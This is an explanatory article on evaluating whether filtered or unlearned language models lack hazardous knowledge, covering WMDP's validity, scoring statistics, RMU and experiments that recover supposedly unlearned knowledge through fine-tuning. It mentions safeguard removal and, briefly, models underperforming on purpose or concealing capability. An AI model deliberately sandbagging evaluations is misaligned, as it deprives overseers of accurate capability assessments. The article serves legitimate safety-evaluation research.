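# Testing Whether Filtered Language Models Lack Hazardous Knowledge

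## What it means for a filtered model to lack knowledge

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, developers take an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet, and adjust the model's internal numbers (its parameters) until its predictions come closer to real text. Whatever the model can later state about chemistry or chess is a by-product of predicting text about those subjects, since nobody enters facts directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes how a broad set of skills appeared in systems that developers had trained on this one task.

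If a model's knowledge comes from text, a developer who does not want the model to help with weapons can remove the relevant text before pretraining. This is called pretraining-data filtering. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered out biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) filtered out medical content, as a harmless stand-in, and found that removing single tokens (words or pieces of words) was more effective than removing whole documents. A filtered model is one trained from scratch on the reduced data. Its natural comparison is the unfiltered baseline, a matching model trained in the same way on the full data.

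Developers can also change a model after pretraining. Fine-tuning trains the model a little further on a smaller, chosen set of texts, and is one way to turn a raw text predictor into a chatbot that answers some questions and declines others. Unlearning methods change a trained model so that it no longer shows certain knowledge. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that engineers cannot find and delete a fact in a model's parameters as they would delete a row in a database, and that most unlearning methods for generative models only make unwanted outputs less likely. The survey *SoK* (2025) treats suppressing knowledge as a more practical aim than erasing it, because complete erasure is so hard to guarantee.

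### Absent and suppressed knowledge

Two hypothetical models both fail to say correctly how a knight moves. The developers of the first removed every chess book, chess column and game record from its pretraining data. Its chess knowledge is absent, meaning that it never acquired any and somebody would have to teach it. The developers of the second left the chess in, then fine-tuned the model not to discuss it. Its chess knowledge is suppressed, meaning that it still stores what it learned but does not show it in ordinary answers.

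The difference matters for misuse. A user might get the muted model to discuss chess by rewording the question, or by briefly fine-tuning it on a handful of games, after which it might also discuss openings that none of those games contained. The bookless model would have to be taught those openings too. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that people with few resources may be able to bring out a latent capability, while having to teach a model the capability is a higher and more predictable barrier.

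Absence is clearer as a definition than as a description of real models. Chess turns up in novels, obituaries and film scripts, so a filter will miss some of it. Bogen and colleagues argue more generally that retraining without chosen data, which the unlearning literature often calls its "gold standard", removes text that somebody has identified but cannot target a pattern that runs through everything else. A narrow filter leaves enough text for the model to learn chess, while a wide one also removes draughts and much medieval history.

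Models can also infer facts that no document states. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned a model only on the distances between an unnamed city and other cities. The model then identified the city as Paris and used that fact to answer further questions. It presumably already knew a lot about Paris, so it was recognizing a familiar city, not reconstructing a subject missing from its training data. Still, removing explicit statements of a fact leaves in place the hints that imply it.

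Lacking knowledge, in this sense, refers only to what is in the model's parameters. A model trained without a chess rulebook may still play legal chess if the prompt includes one. O'Brien and colleagues found a similar result in biology, where their filtered models did well on questions that came with a passage containing the answer.

A perfectly filtered model would be the ideal baseline for studying suppression. In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) want a model trained from scratch on a corpus that provably excludes a concept. They judge it too expensive to build, so they use questions about invented authors, whom no model can have read about. Filtered models come close to that ideal, but without proof that their training data excludes the concept.

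### Why a model scores low, and why it scores high

Most evidence about what a model knows comes from test scores, and a score is a performance. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence (having a capability) from performance (successfully showing it), so that a failed performance does not imply a missing competence. A low score on a chess test has at least five possible causes:

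- The model lacks the knowledge.
- The model refuses. A grader who marks "I can't discuss chess" as wrong gives the muted model the same zero as the bookless one.
- The format is unfamiliar. A model fresh from pretraining may have learned how a knight moves and still fail to reply with the letter C.
- The model is weak in general. It fails chess questions for the same reasons that it fails history questions.
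- The model underperforms on purpose, because of its instructions or its training. This is a remote worry for a small model that has only ever predicted text, and less remote for a large one with a lot of later training.

A high score also has several possible explanations. The model may have the knowledge being tested. It may guess well because the wrong options look implausible even without the question. Or it may infer the answer from related knowledge that the filter left in place, as someone who knows draughts could guess that a chess player wants to capture pieces.

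Low scores are harder to interpret than high ones. If guessing is ruled out, a correct answer shows that the model can produce it, but a wrong answer shows only that this attempt to get it failed. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, describes it as widely accepted that tests give only a lower bound on capability, and credits Barnett and Thiergart (2024) with stating this plainly. The usual reason is that another prompt or more fine-tuning might have worked. Mahran adds a formal result that no behavioural test can expose a model that exactly imitates a weaker one. This result assumes perfect concealment, so it limits what anyone can prove but is not evidence that existing models conceal anything.

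Failing to elicit chess from a model therefore gives only a lower bound, possibly zero, on what the model knows about chess. An argument that the knowledge is absent also needs evidence from the record of what went into the training data. That record supports absence for the bookless model and counts against it for the muted model.

### What each kind of test can exclude

A filtered model may fail the chess test because it is weak in general, and no question format solves this problem. Comparing the model with the unfiltered baseline does. If the baseline passes the test, and the filtered model matches it on history and arithmetic, then general weakness is a poor explanation for the filtered model's failure. The question formats differ in how they deal with the other explanations.

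A multiple-choice test gives the model a question with lettered options, and the model picks a letter. Grading is easy, and the grader can also read the probability that the model assigns to each letter, so a written refusal need not spoil the result. But the format cannot rule out guessing from the options. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) measured how far such guessing can go by fine-tuning a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. The model scored 39% on MMLU, a broad four-option exam where chance is 25%, and 41% on a ten-option successor where chance is 10%. A model taking the ordinary test may not use these shortcuts, but a score in that range does not demonstrate knowledge.

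In **cloze scoring**, the grader attaches each answer to the question in turn and records the probability the model gives it as a continuation. The model never sees the options side by side, so unfamiliarity with lettered options cannot affect the score, and neither can comparison between them. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) recommends cloze scoring for smaller models that have had only pretraining, which often cannot use the lettered form. In the published scores it collected for Llama 3 8B on a school-science benchmark, the model got 60.2% with cloze scoring and 78.6% with lettered options. Cloze scoring cannot handle "none of the above", and it tends to favour short answers unless the grader corrects for length.

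In a free-response test, the model gets a question without answer options and writes an answer, which a person or a second model compares with a reference answer. On a set of mathematics problems, Chandak and colleagues found that this kind of grading agreed almost perfectly with a rule-based check of the written answers (0.97 on a scale where 1 is full agreement). Agreement was only 0.26 for multiple choice, mostly because it passed models that could not produce the answer. A low free-response score does not prove that knowledge was removed, because refusal, poor writing or deliberate underperformance could also cause it. A model may also score high by inferring answers it doesn't already know.

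When a model processes a question, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A **linear probe** is a simple predictor that researchers fit to those numbers to see whether they can read the answer from them. Because the probe doesn't rely on the model's written reply, it can detect knowledge even when the model refuses to answer. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) gives the theoretical reason, which is that the last stage of a model can become insensitive to information that earlier stages still carry.

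A successful probe needs a control, because its predictor may have learned the answer from its own training examples. A failed probe does not show that the model lacks the knowledge. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) found that an internal readout fell to the level of never-known items after unlearning, but the paper acknowledges that light fine-tuning can restore some of that knowledge. Peleg and colleagues used geometric measures of the activations instead of a probe, and these separated Harry Potter from invented authors in all ten models they tested. In unlearned models, whether higher values went with more or less recovery depended on the method of attack.

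In **fine-tuning elicitation**, researchers train the model further and measure whether the capability appears, and how fast. This handles refusal and unfamiliar formats better than any prompt can, and it has exposed [knowledge in unlearned models that had scored near chance]. But training can also teach the model something new. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that a gain after fine-tuning does not by itself show whether the training elicited the capability or created it.

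Researchers usually judge whether a model lacked knowledge by how quickly it learns the material in fine-tuning, since stored knowledge should return faster than new knowledge is learned. This test can mislead. *DETER* (2026) filtered medical text from the pretraining data of models with up to about a billion parameters. The largest filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical abstracts to predict such text as well as the unfiltered baseline. Quick recovery on this measure therefore cannot by itself prove that a model already had the knowledge. Part of an early gain may come from learning the style of the text. Donoway and colleagues show with toy models that learning the answer format produces a quick early improvement, distinct from gaining the capability. They propose measuring in bits how much fine-tuning adds. For each training example, they take the model's loss on the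 answer when it first sees the example, subtract the finished model's loss on new examples, and sum the differences.

### Reading a score near chance

Filtered models often score close to random guessing, where small differences matter a lot. The chance-corrected score is the model's accuracy minus the accuracy of random guessing. With four options, a model with 35% accuracy has a chance-corrected score of 10 points. If it knows some of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest, it knows 0.10/0.75, or about 13%, of them, not 10% (own calculation).

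The score also depends on which questions happened to be in the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool and gives the standard error of an accuracy *p* on *n* questions as

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A model that scores at chance may still know a few of the answers. O'Brien and colleagues drew a subset of 868 questions from WMDP, a public multiple-choice benchmark used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. On a test of that size, a score of 35% has a standard error of about 1.6 points and a 95% interval (1.96 standard errors either way) of about 32% to 38%. A model that guessed every answer would usually score between 22% and 28%. A model that knew 3% of the answers, about 26 questions, and guessed the rest would average just over 27%, which is within the range for pure guessing (own calculations).

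The difference between two models' scores includes the sampling error of both. Suppose the baseline scores 35% and the filtered model 32%. Treating the scores as independent gives a standard error of about 2.3 points for the three-point gap. Miller recommends comparing the models question by question, which removes the noise that comes from some questions being harder for both models. If the correlation between their answers is 0.5, the standard error drops to 1.6 points, but the gap still falls short of the usual 95% threshold for statistical significance (own calculations).

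The formula assumes that questions are independent, but questions about the same passage are not. On one reading-comprehension benchmark, Miller found that accounting for this tripled the estimated error. The formula also doesn't account for a wrong assumption about the score a model can get without knowledge. If a model can score 39% from the answer options alone, subtracting 25 points for guessing leaves 14 points that look like knowledge but may not be.

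### Whether the test measures the right thing

Construct validity is how well a test measures what it is said to measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles presented evidence of their benchmark's construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

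Construct validity is an idea from psychology with several parts, which Freiesleben (2026) applies to language models in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*. Content validity means that the test covers its subject, so a chess test should include openings and endgames as well as the names of the pieces. Convergent validity means that scores agree with those on related tests, so a model that does well on multiple-choice chess questions should also do well when it has to write the moves down. Discriminant validity means that scores don't depend on unrelated abilities. If chess scores rise whenever a model gets better at handling lettered options, the test is partly measuring that skill. Criterion validity means that scores predict real outcomes, in this case winning chess games.

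A test's coverage is especially doubtful when the test and the filter come from the same list of topics, because a model could fail every question and still know whatever the list left out. Showing that a test predicts a model's ability to cause harm is even harder. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the biology questions in WMDP test factual knowledge and do not directly measure this ability, which may also require skills such as working with images and operating tools. Researchers also cannot check a test of hazardous biology against real outcomes, as they could check a chess test against tournament results, because nobody will stage the event it is meant to predict.

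## WMDP: multiple-choice questions as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge

A good test of whether a model knows how to make a weapon would contain questions and answers that could help someone make one. Governments and AI companies have kept many such tests private. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, accept that fear of spreading dangerous information probably explains part of the secrecy. They doubt that it is the only reason, because companies also withhold harmless-looking details such as the range of possible scores.

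Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, objected to the private tests because each covered only a few specific scenarios and outside researchers could not use them to study or reduce the risk. A model could do badly on such a test and still be useful to an attacker in some other way. They instead built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a public set of 3,668 four-option questions that cost more than $200,000 to develop. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions. The team came from the Center for AI Safety (a research nonprofit), the data company Scale AI, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and universities and other organisations.

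WMDP was designed both to measure hazardous knowledge and to give unlearning researchers the goal of lowering a model's WMDP accuracy while maintaining its scores on general tests. The paper introduced an unlearning method, RMU, for this purpose. It mentions filtering pretraining data only briefly, as a proposal whose effects fine-tuning might undo. Researchers who test filtered models with WMDP are therefore using a test designed around unlearning.

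### Asking about the neighbourhood of a hazard

The question writers started from threat models, which describe the stages an attacker would have to go through, and wrote questions that an attacker might run into along the way. WMDP tests the middle of three levels of knowledge that Li and colleagues distinguish. The lowest level is general science, which a model should keep, and the highest is the hazardous knowledge itself, which nobody should publish.

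A question belongs in WMDP if its subject is a precursor, a neighbour or a component of something hazardous. If the hazard were breaking into a safe, understanding how combination locks work would be a precursor, opening a cheap padlock would be a neighbour, and drilling hardened steel would be a component. The paper illustrates precursors with biology, neighbours with chemistry and components with cybersecurity.

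At least two experts from different organisations checked each question for quality. Experts also flagged questions that looked too sensitive, and the team dropped these immediately. In biology and chemistry, the fields of most concern, two more experts reviewed every question for sensitivity. The team had the set assessed against US export-control rules before publishing it.

WMDP has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, and they are unevenly spread within each subject. About 62% of the cybersecurity questions (own calculation) concern finding weaknesses and preparing to exploit them, a stage of an attack that Li and colleagues deliberately emphasised because it is often the hardest. Only 20 questions concern the reconnaissance that comes before it. In chemistry, 127 of the 408 questions fall under general knowledge. A single percentage for each subject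 does not show this unevenness, so two models with the same score may have different gaps in their knowledge.

The publication rule is a more awkward limit on content validity. The team left out sensitive questions and says it could not even list some areas of biology publicly. The omissions therefore fall mostly where the knowledge is most dangerous, so WMDP's value depends on how well the published questions stand in for the missing ones.

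### How a model takes the test

The standard procedure is zero-shot, meaning that the prompt contains no worked examples. The prompt consists of a short instruction, the question and four lettered options, and ends where the answer should begin. The grader records whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model rates most probable as the next token. Li and colleagues used a common software package to keep the prompts uniform, since small changes in wording can change a model's score.

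Comparing the probabilities of the answer letters also lets a grader score a model that would refuse to answer. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen et al., 2025) adopted this kind of scoring to measure a model's knowledge separately from its tendency to refuse. Suppose a model gives a 90% probability to starting its reply with a refusal, 4% to the letter B and 2% to each of the other letters. A user would most likely get a refusal, but the grader records B and gives the model the point if B is correct.

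Their results suggest that the separation works for ordinary refusal training. When they removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3 models, compliance with dangerous requests rose from typically under 5% to as much as 95%, but accuracy on the WMDP biology questions barely changed. This shows that the score does not depend much on willingness to help, which is useful evidence of discriminant validity.

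But the method only recovers an answer that still shows in the model's ranking of the four letters. If an unlearning method scrambles that ranking, the score falls to chance even if the knowledge survives deeper in the model. The grader also reads the ranking before the model writes any reasoning, so it misses answers the model could have worked out step by step.

The obvious alternative is to grade written replies, and refusals seem to lower WMDP scores only slightly. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which compares a coding model called CWM with three others, found that only one of the four refused any questions. That model, gpt-oss-120b, refused 0.6% of the biology questions and 1.7% of the chemistry questions, or about eight and seven questions (own calculation). Even if the graders marked every refusal as wrong and the model knew all of those answers, refusals would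 have lowered each score by less than two points.

### What a low score supports

Li and colleagues write that models with a low WMDP score "likely lack the knowledge needed to help with malicious use". They add that high-scoring models are not necessarily unsafe, because they may be unable to combine what they know into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. Ho and Berg say much the same about biology benchmarks in general. They consider poor performance a good sign that a model adds little risk, but find good performance highly ambiguous.

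A correct answer is decent evidence that a model has a piece of knowledge, but weak evidence that the model is dangerous. Low scores are still harder to interpret than high ones, because concluding that a model lacks hazardous knowledge requires inferring first that its wrong answers reflect missing knowledge, and then that a model missing the tested knowledge also lacks hazardous knowledge.

Li and colleagues give a reason to be cautious about the first inference. They also tried linear probes because, they note, a model may have more knowledge than its output probabilities reveal. They could more safely have said that low-scoring models fail to show the knowledge under this test.

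The strength of the second inference depends on the kind of question. Missing precursors are fairly strong evidence, since it is hard to have advanced knowledge of a subject without its basics. Missing components are strong evidence if the attacker cannot do without them. Missing neighbours are weaker evidence. Someone who cannot open a padlock probably cannot open a safe either, but only because people tend to learn both skills or neither.

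A model trained on ordinary text that knows about one subject probably knows about neighbouring ones too, because documents about them tend to come from the same places. Filtering or unlearning can break this pattern. A filter that recognises padlock manuals very well but safe manuals less well would produce a model that scores low on questions about padlocks but still knows something about safes, which the low score is meant to rule out. The material used for unlearning can also overlap with the test's sources. The biology texts that Li and colleagues used RMU to make a model forget included papers from which the question writers had drawn WMDP questions. Li and colleagues warn that relying on WMDP alone could give "a false sense of model safety after unlearning".

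WMDP may also measure general ability rather than hazardous knowledge in particular. Across the four unmodified models in the 2024 paper, WMDP biology scores rise in the same order as scores on MMLU, the broad exam, with a correlation of about 0.97 (own calculation). Four models are very few, and a better model would be expected to know more biology. Still, the correlation is one more reason to interpret a filtered model's WMDP score only in comparison with its unfiltered baseline's.

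### Why a high score does not show danger

The second half of this interpretation is better supported, mainly because it makes a weaker claim. Li and colleagues point out that a model might have memorised a fact without understanding it. They think this is especially likely in biology, where many questions come from open-access papers that were probably in the training data. Some answers can also be guessed from the options alone, and later researchers built corrected subsets to address this. In either case, a model could answer correctly without being able to use what it knows.

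Human scores also suggest that WMDP is a limited measure of practical ability. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* gives a human expert baseline of 60% on WMDP, against about 87% for o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. This gap does not show that o1 was the more capable biologist. Specialists can run experiments in their own field even if they miss questions outside it, and a model trained on enough text can answer the questions well without being able to run any experiments.

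Evidence of criterion validity is missing. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that it remains unclear whether good results on biology benchmarks mean that models help novices. SecureBio contributed to WMDP and builds such benchmarks itself, and its *2025 in Review* also calls the link between benchmark performance and real-world risk an open question.

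To better estimate actual danger, Dombrowski and colleagues multiplied a model's WMDP accuracy by the rate at which it complies with dangerous requests. A model therefore scores zero if it always refuses or knows nothing. They acknowledge one weakness in the calculation, that WMDP's questions are themselves benign. If models answer dangerous questions less accurately, the product overstates the danger.

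### The check against more sensitive questions

The 2024 paper includes one direct test of whether WMDP tracks more dangerous knowledge. During development, Li and colleagues had removed 122 biology questions for containing sensitive information. They kept these as a private set and gave them to Zephyr-7B, an open chat model with about 7 billion parameters, before and after unlearning with RMU. They scored the answers the same way as for the public questions.

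Unlearning reduced the model's accuracy on the public biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%. Li and colleagues report that accuracy on the private set was similar to accuracy on WMDP both before and after unlearning, and conclude that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge.

Performance also fell on questions that nobody outside the project had seen, which is encouraging because it shows that RMU did more than disable the published questions. But the comparison covers only one model, before and after RMU. The paper does not measure how strongly the two scores are related, and a correlation coefficient would be meaningless here because a straight line fits any two points perfectly. To estimate how well WMDP predicts private scores, researchers would need many models with different scores, preferably including some that do well on one set of questions and badly on the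 other.

The private set is also small. If the true accuracies were close to the public ones, each private score would have a 95% interval of roughly ±8 points (own calculation). Public and private accuracy could therefore differ meaningfully even where the scores are called "similar". After unlearning, such a gap could mean that a model knows some of the answers rather than guessing.

Both question sets came out of the same process, with the same threat models and the same format. Any flaw they share, such as options that give the answer away, would make their scores agree for the wrong reason. The agreement is therefore evidence of convergent validity between two closely related tests, not of criterion validity. Elsewhere in the paper, Li and colleagues cite the check as an empirical demonstration that models with lower WMDP scores are less capable of malicious use. This overstates the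 result, because they measured answers to more sensitive questions and did not measure use of any kind.

The result also may not carry over to filtered models. RMU disrupts a model's internal activations on text that resembles the material it is told to forget, and the private questions presumably resemble that material as much as the public ones do, so it isn't surprising that both scores fell together. A filter works on documents, and whether it removes the sources behind the private questions as thoroughly as those behind the public ones depends on its rules and the training data. The check covered only biology, and Li and colleagues report no equivalent for chemistry or cybersecurity.

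### What factual questions leave out

Even a perfect test of facts would miss much of the work of building a weapon. Ho and Berg compare WMDP's questions to a science quiz, and suspect the questions take this form because the benchmark was meant to support unlearning research, not to measure practical laboratory knowledge.

**Practical know-how** is the most familiar omission. Some of what an experimenter knows is tacit, meaning hard to put into words, and part of that is physical skill learned only by doing the work. Li and colleagues say their biology questions cover some tacit knowledge, such as how to troubleshoot an experiment. Multiple-choice questions can test that kind of knowledge, at least in part, but not physical skill. Ho and Berg think sceptics may overstate the importance of physical skill, since expert discussions of the risk treat it as one of several obstacles. Another obstacle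 is access to a laboratory, which a written quiz also can't measure.

Li and colleagues reply to the objection that facts were never the real bottleneck. They argue that automation and outsourcing may make equipment and materials easier to get, that some knowledge helps people get around the remaining obstacles, and that knowledge of worse threats raises the expected harm even if the obstacles stay. These are good reasons to measure knowledge, but a knowledge score still doesn't measure capability.

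WMDP's questions are also separate from one another, so they do not test planning. Answering 400 of them correctly does not show that a model can decide which facts matter, put steps in order or notice that one has failed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which includes WMDP's chemistry questions among its safety tests, says the benchmark does not show whether a model would assist someone in conversation or could use its knowledge in a task with several steps. The cybersecurity questions are closest to real work because some require the model to interpret code or network data, but the model still only chooses from a list of answers.

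WMDP also leaves out images and tools. Laboratory problems often appear as a picture of a result that looks wrong, so one newer virology test includes such pictures. In ordinary use, a model may also be able to search the literature or run software. A search tool is a reason to doubt that a low-scoring model is safe, because the model could look up what it never learned. The skills that WMDP doesn't test mostly raise a different doubt, which is whether a high-scoring model is dangerous.

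### Scores in 2026 and the problem of saturation

A benchmark is saturated when so many models do well on it that it no longer distinguishes between them. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) sets the threshold at a critical mass of models scoring above 90%. By that rule, the published scores below suggest that WMDP is close to saturation in biology but not in chemistry. The scores for GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, come from Li and colleagues (2024). The other scores and their 95% confidence intervals come from the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*.

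| Model | Biology | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.2% | 64.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4% ± 1.8 | 76.5% ± 4.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3% ± 1.9 | 73.3% ± 4.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2% ± 2.0 | 65.9% ± 4.6 |
| CWM | 78.1% ± 2.3 | 64.6% ± 4.5 |

The two teams may not have used identical procedures, so small differences between GPT-4 and the other models mean little. GPT-4 had already scored 82% in biology when the benchmark came out, which left later models little room to improve. The two best models in the 2026 report are a tenth of a point apart, far inside the margin of error, and neither was among the strongest models of that year. Cybersecurity left more room for improvement, since GPT-4 initially scored 55.3%.

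In June 2025, Ho and Berg called WMDP largely saturated. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* tracked 27 models across eight tests, including WMDP's biology questions, and found that models had outperformed human experts on several of the tests. In August 2026, Ellison, Lee and colleagues analyzed individual tasks in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*. They used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how hard each item is and how well it separates stronger from weaker test-takers. They found that many tasks in dual-use biology benchmarks no longer gave information about new models, but that a set of difficult tasks still did, and that recent progress was concentrated in that set.

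Developers have kept using WMDP anyway. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* has a section on it, next to one on a harder virology test. For leading models, WMDP can now do little more than confirm the undisputed fact that they know the material.

Saturation matters much less for filtered models, because the scores of interest are at the low end of the scale. An easy test even helps, because the baseline scores well, which leaves room for a large drop. Dombrowski and colleagues found that a Llama 3 model with only about a billion parameters scored around 55% in biology. If filtering lowered that score to 25%, the drop would be about 16 times its standard error (own calculation, treating the two scores as independent). A smaller or less thoroughly trained baseline might score close to chance, and then even removing all the hazardous knowledge would lower the score only slightly.

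For filtering studies, the age of the questions is a bigger problem than saturation. They have been public since 2024, so later models may have trained on copies of them or on pages discussing them. A filter that removes text on the same topics would probably remove those copies too, so part of the gap between the baseline and the filtered model could come from the baseline having seen the test. To deal with memorised facts, Li and colleagues suggested writing new questions from papers published after a model's training data ends. This would also remove the baseline's advantage from having seen the test, but it would change what a filtering study measures, because neither model would have read the papers.

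## Unlearned models that scored near chance but kept the knowledge

In 2024, Li and colleagues applied RMU to three open chat models that had scored between 64% and 75% on WMDP's biology questions. Afterwards the models scored between 31% and 34%, not far above guessing. All three had learned the material in pretraining, and researchers who later tested RMU recovered most of the knowledge it had seemed to remove.

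### What RMU does inside a model

RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) is a short round of fine-tuning that works on a model's activations, not on its answers. It needs some hazardous text and some harmless text. Li and colleagues chose one layer of the model (one of the stages through which it processes text) and trained the model to minimise the average of

$$\lVert h(x_{\text{hazardous}}) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert h(x_{\text{harmless}}) - h_0(x_{\text{harmless}}) \rVert^2$$

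Here *h* is the layer's activations during unlearning, and *h*₀ is the original model's activations at that layer. The first term pushes the activations on hazardous text towards a fixed random direction *u*, with a size set by *c*. The second term penalises any change in the activations on harmless text, and α sets the weight of this penalty. After training, hazardous text produces very large activations at this layer, and the later layers can make little use of them.

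The RMU formula doesn't refer to any stored facts. An earlier version of the method steered activations towards those of a novice, but its developers found that the benefit came from making the activations larger, and that a random direction worked just as well. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes the effect as flooding the model with "junk" whenever the subject is hazardous. Clearing the junk made the model mostly coherent again and restored a significant part of its hazardous knowledge, though not all.

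The published scores looked excellent. The table shows each model's results before and after RMU. All are percentages except those for MT-Bench, a graded test of conversation.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 7.65 → 7.59 |
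| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

Three older unlearning methods did much worse than RMU on Zephyr, leaving its biology score between 44% and 60% while lowering its MMLU score by 7 to 17 points. RMU was not perfectly precise either. Zephyr's score on MMLU's virology questions halved, from 52.4% to 25.9%, and its computer security score fell by 20 points, while its college biology score fell by only five.

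Li and colleagues also trained linear probes on every layer of the unlearned models, using half of the WMDP questions for training and the other half for testing. The probes did only slightly better than chance, from which they inferred that RMU does more than hide information superficially. But a failed probe is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone, especially here, because RMU works by corrupting the activations that a probe takes as input.

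The same paper also has evidence that RMU may leave the knowledge in place. The researchers changed only three layers, and they note that RMU therefore "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". In an appendix, they fine-tuned an unlearned model on the cybersecurity texts it was meant to forget, and its WMDP score recovered. They considered this outside the scope of their work, because a company that keeps a model on its own servers can always apply unlearning after any fine-tuning. The texts may have brought back knowledge the model still had or taught it again.

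### Splitting the facts into two groups

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to separate these two possibilities. They start from a strict definition of removal. Suppose a model knows that the World Health Organization dates from 1948, not 1949. If an unlearning method has removed this fact, the remaining parameters should contain no trace of which year was right. Had the true answer been 1949, the parameters should have come out the same, apart from random variation in training. Formally, the mutual information between the unlearned parameters *U*(θ) and the answer *Y* is zero:

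$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

The definition applies only to facts that nobody could work out from other knowledge. Researchers cannot calculate this quantity for a language model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an experiment:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that give no clue to one another.
2. Divide them at random into a retraining group and a held-out group.
3. Unlearn both groups.
4. Fine-tune the model on the retraining group only, then test it on the held-out group.

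Suppose the facts are the dates of chess tournaments. Learning that one tournament took place in 1927 doesn't help the model date another. If the model gives the correct held-out dates after step 4, it cannot have learned them from the retraining group, so they must still have been in its parameters. The retraining made them accessible again, presumably because the same unlearning had blocked both groups and reversing it for one also reversed it for the other.

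The design also doesn't depend on how fast a model relearns, a measure that Deeb and Roger say lacks a reliable baseline. Evaluators can retrain the model extensively without teaching it the held-out answers, provided the facts are independent.

They built four datasets:

- Years, which asks when major events of the 20th century happened.
- MMLU, regrouped into ten broad categories with little in common. They used four for retraining and one as the held-out group, and kept the other five to check that the model had not lost unrelated knowledge.
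- WMDP-Deduped, a version of WMDP without questions that test skills or reuse the same information.
- Random Birthdays, which gives invented people random years of birth. No model could know these, so the researchers first taught them by fine-tuning.

Most experiments used Llama 3 8B and compared RMU with gradient difference, which trains the model to predict the unwanted text badly and other text well, and with a method that trains it on wrong answers. In the main results, the researchers unlearned as strongly as they could while keeping at least 95% of the model's accuracy on unrelated knowledge. They used plain statements for unlearning but multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing, so the model could not simply recover a familiar sentence.

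On the three datasets of knowledge from pretraining, every method failed the test. The published measure is

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{held-out accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

and it was at least 88% throughout. The figure is a little flattering to recovery because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scores 65%, a model that only guesses already has a recovery rate of 38%. A rate of 88% corresponds to a score of 57%, which is 32 of the 40 points above chance, or about 80% (own calculations). Each held-out group had 157 questions and the researchers averaged two runs, so the margin of error is up to 5.5 points. None of this rescues the unlearning methods.

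Even when the researchers applied RMU so strongly on Years that accuracy on unrelated knowledge dropped to 25%, retraining brought back much of the held-out knowledge. They also recovered most of the accuracy lost by the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released. Łucki and colleagues (2024) and others have also recovered unlearned knowledge, and *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes such recovery as a consistent finding of recent work.

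The invented birthdays gave a different result. RMU's recovery rate was again high, but the other two methods had rates below 35%, close to what guessing would produce if the original model knew nearly all the answers. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does, which makes them easier to remove. This is only one dataset, but it suggests that studies that teach a model invented facts and then show that it has forgotten them may overstate how well unlearning removes pretrained knowledge.

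A test for hidden knowledge should also work on a model known to contain some. To make one, the researchers taught a model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then trained it to unlearn some of them by changing only the second half, so the first half kept everything it had learned. The model's accuracy fell to 35% on the birthdays it was meant to forget and stayed at 82% on those it was meant to keep. Retraining on some of the birthdays it was meant to forget raised accuracy on the rest of them to 83%.

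A model that passes the test may still retain the knowledge it was meant to unlearn. Deeb and Roger describe a method that hides each fact in a different part of the model, so that recovering one fact would not help recover the others. The test also does not work for skills such as programming, because nobody can divide a skill into parts that provide no information about each other.

### Whether the test puts the knowledge in

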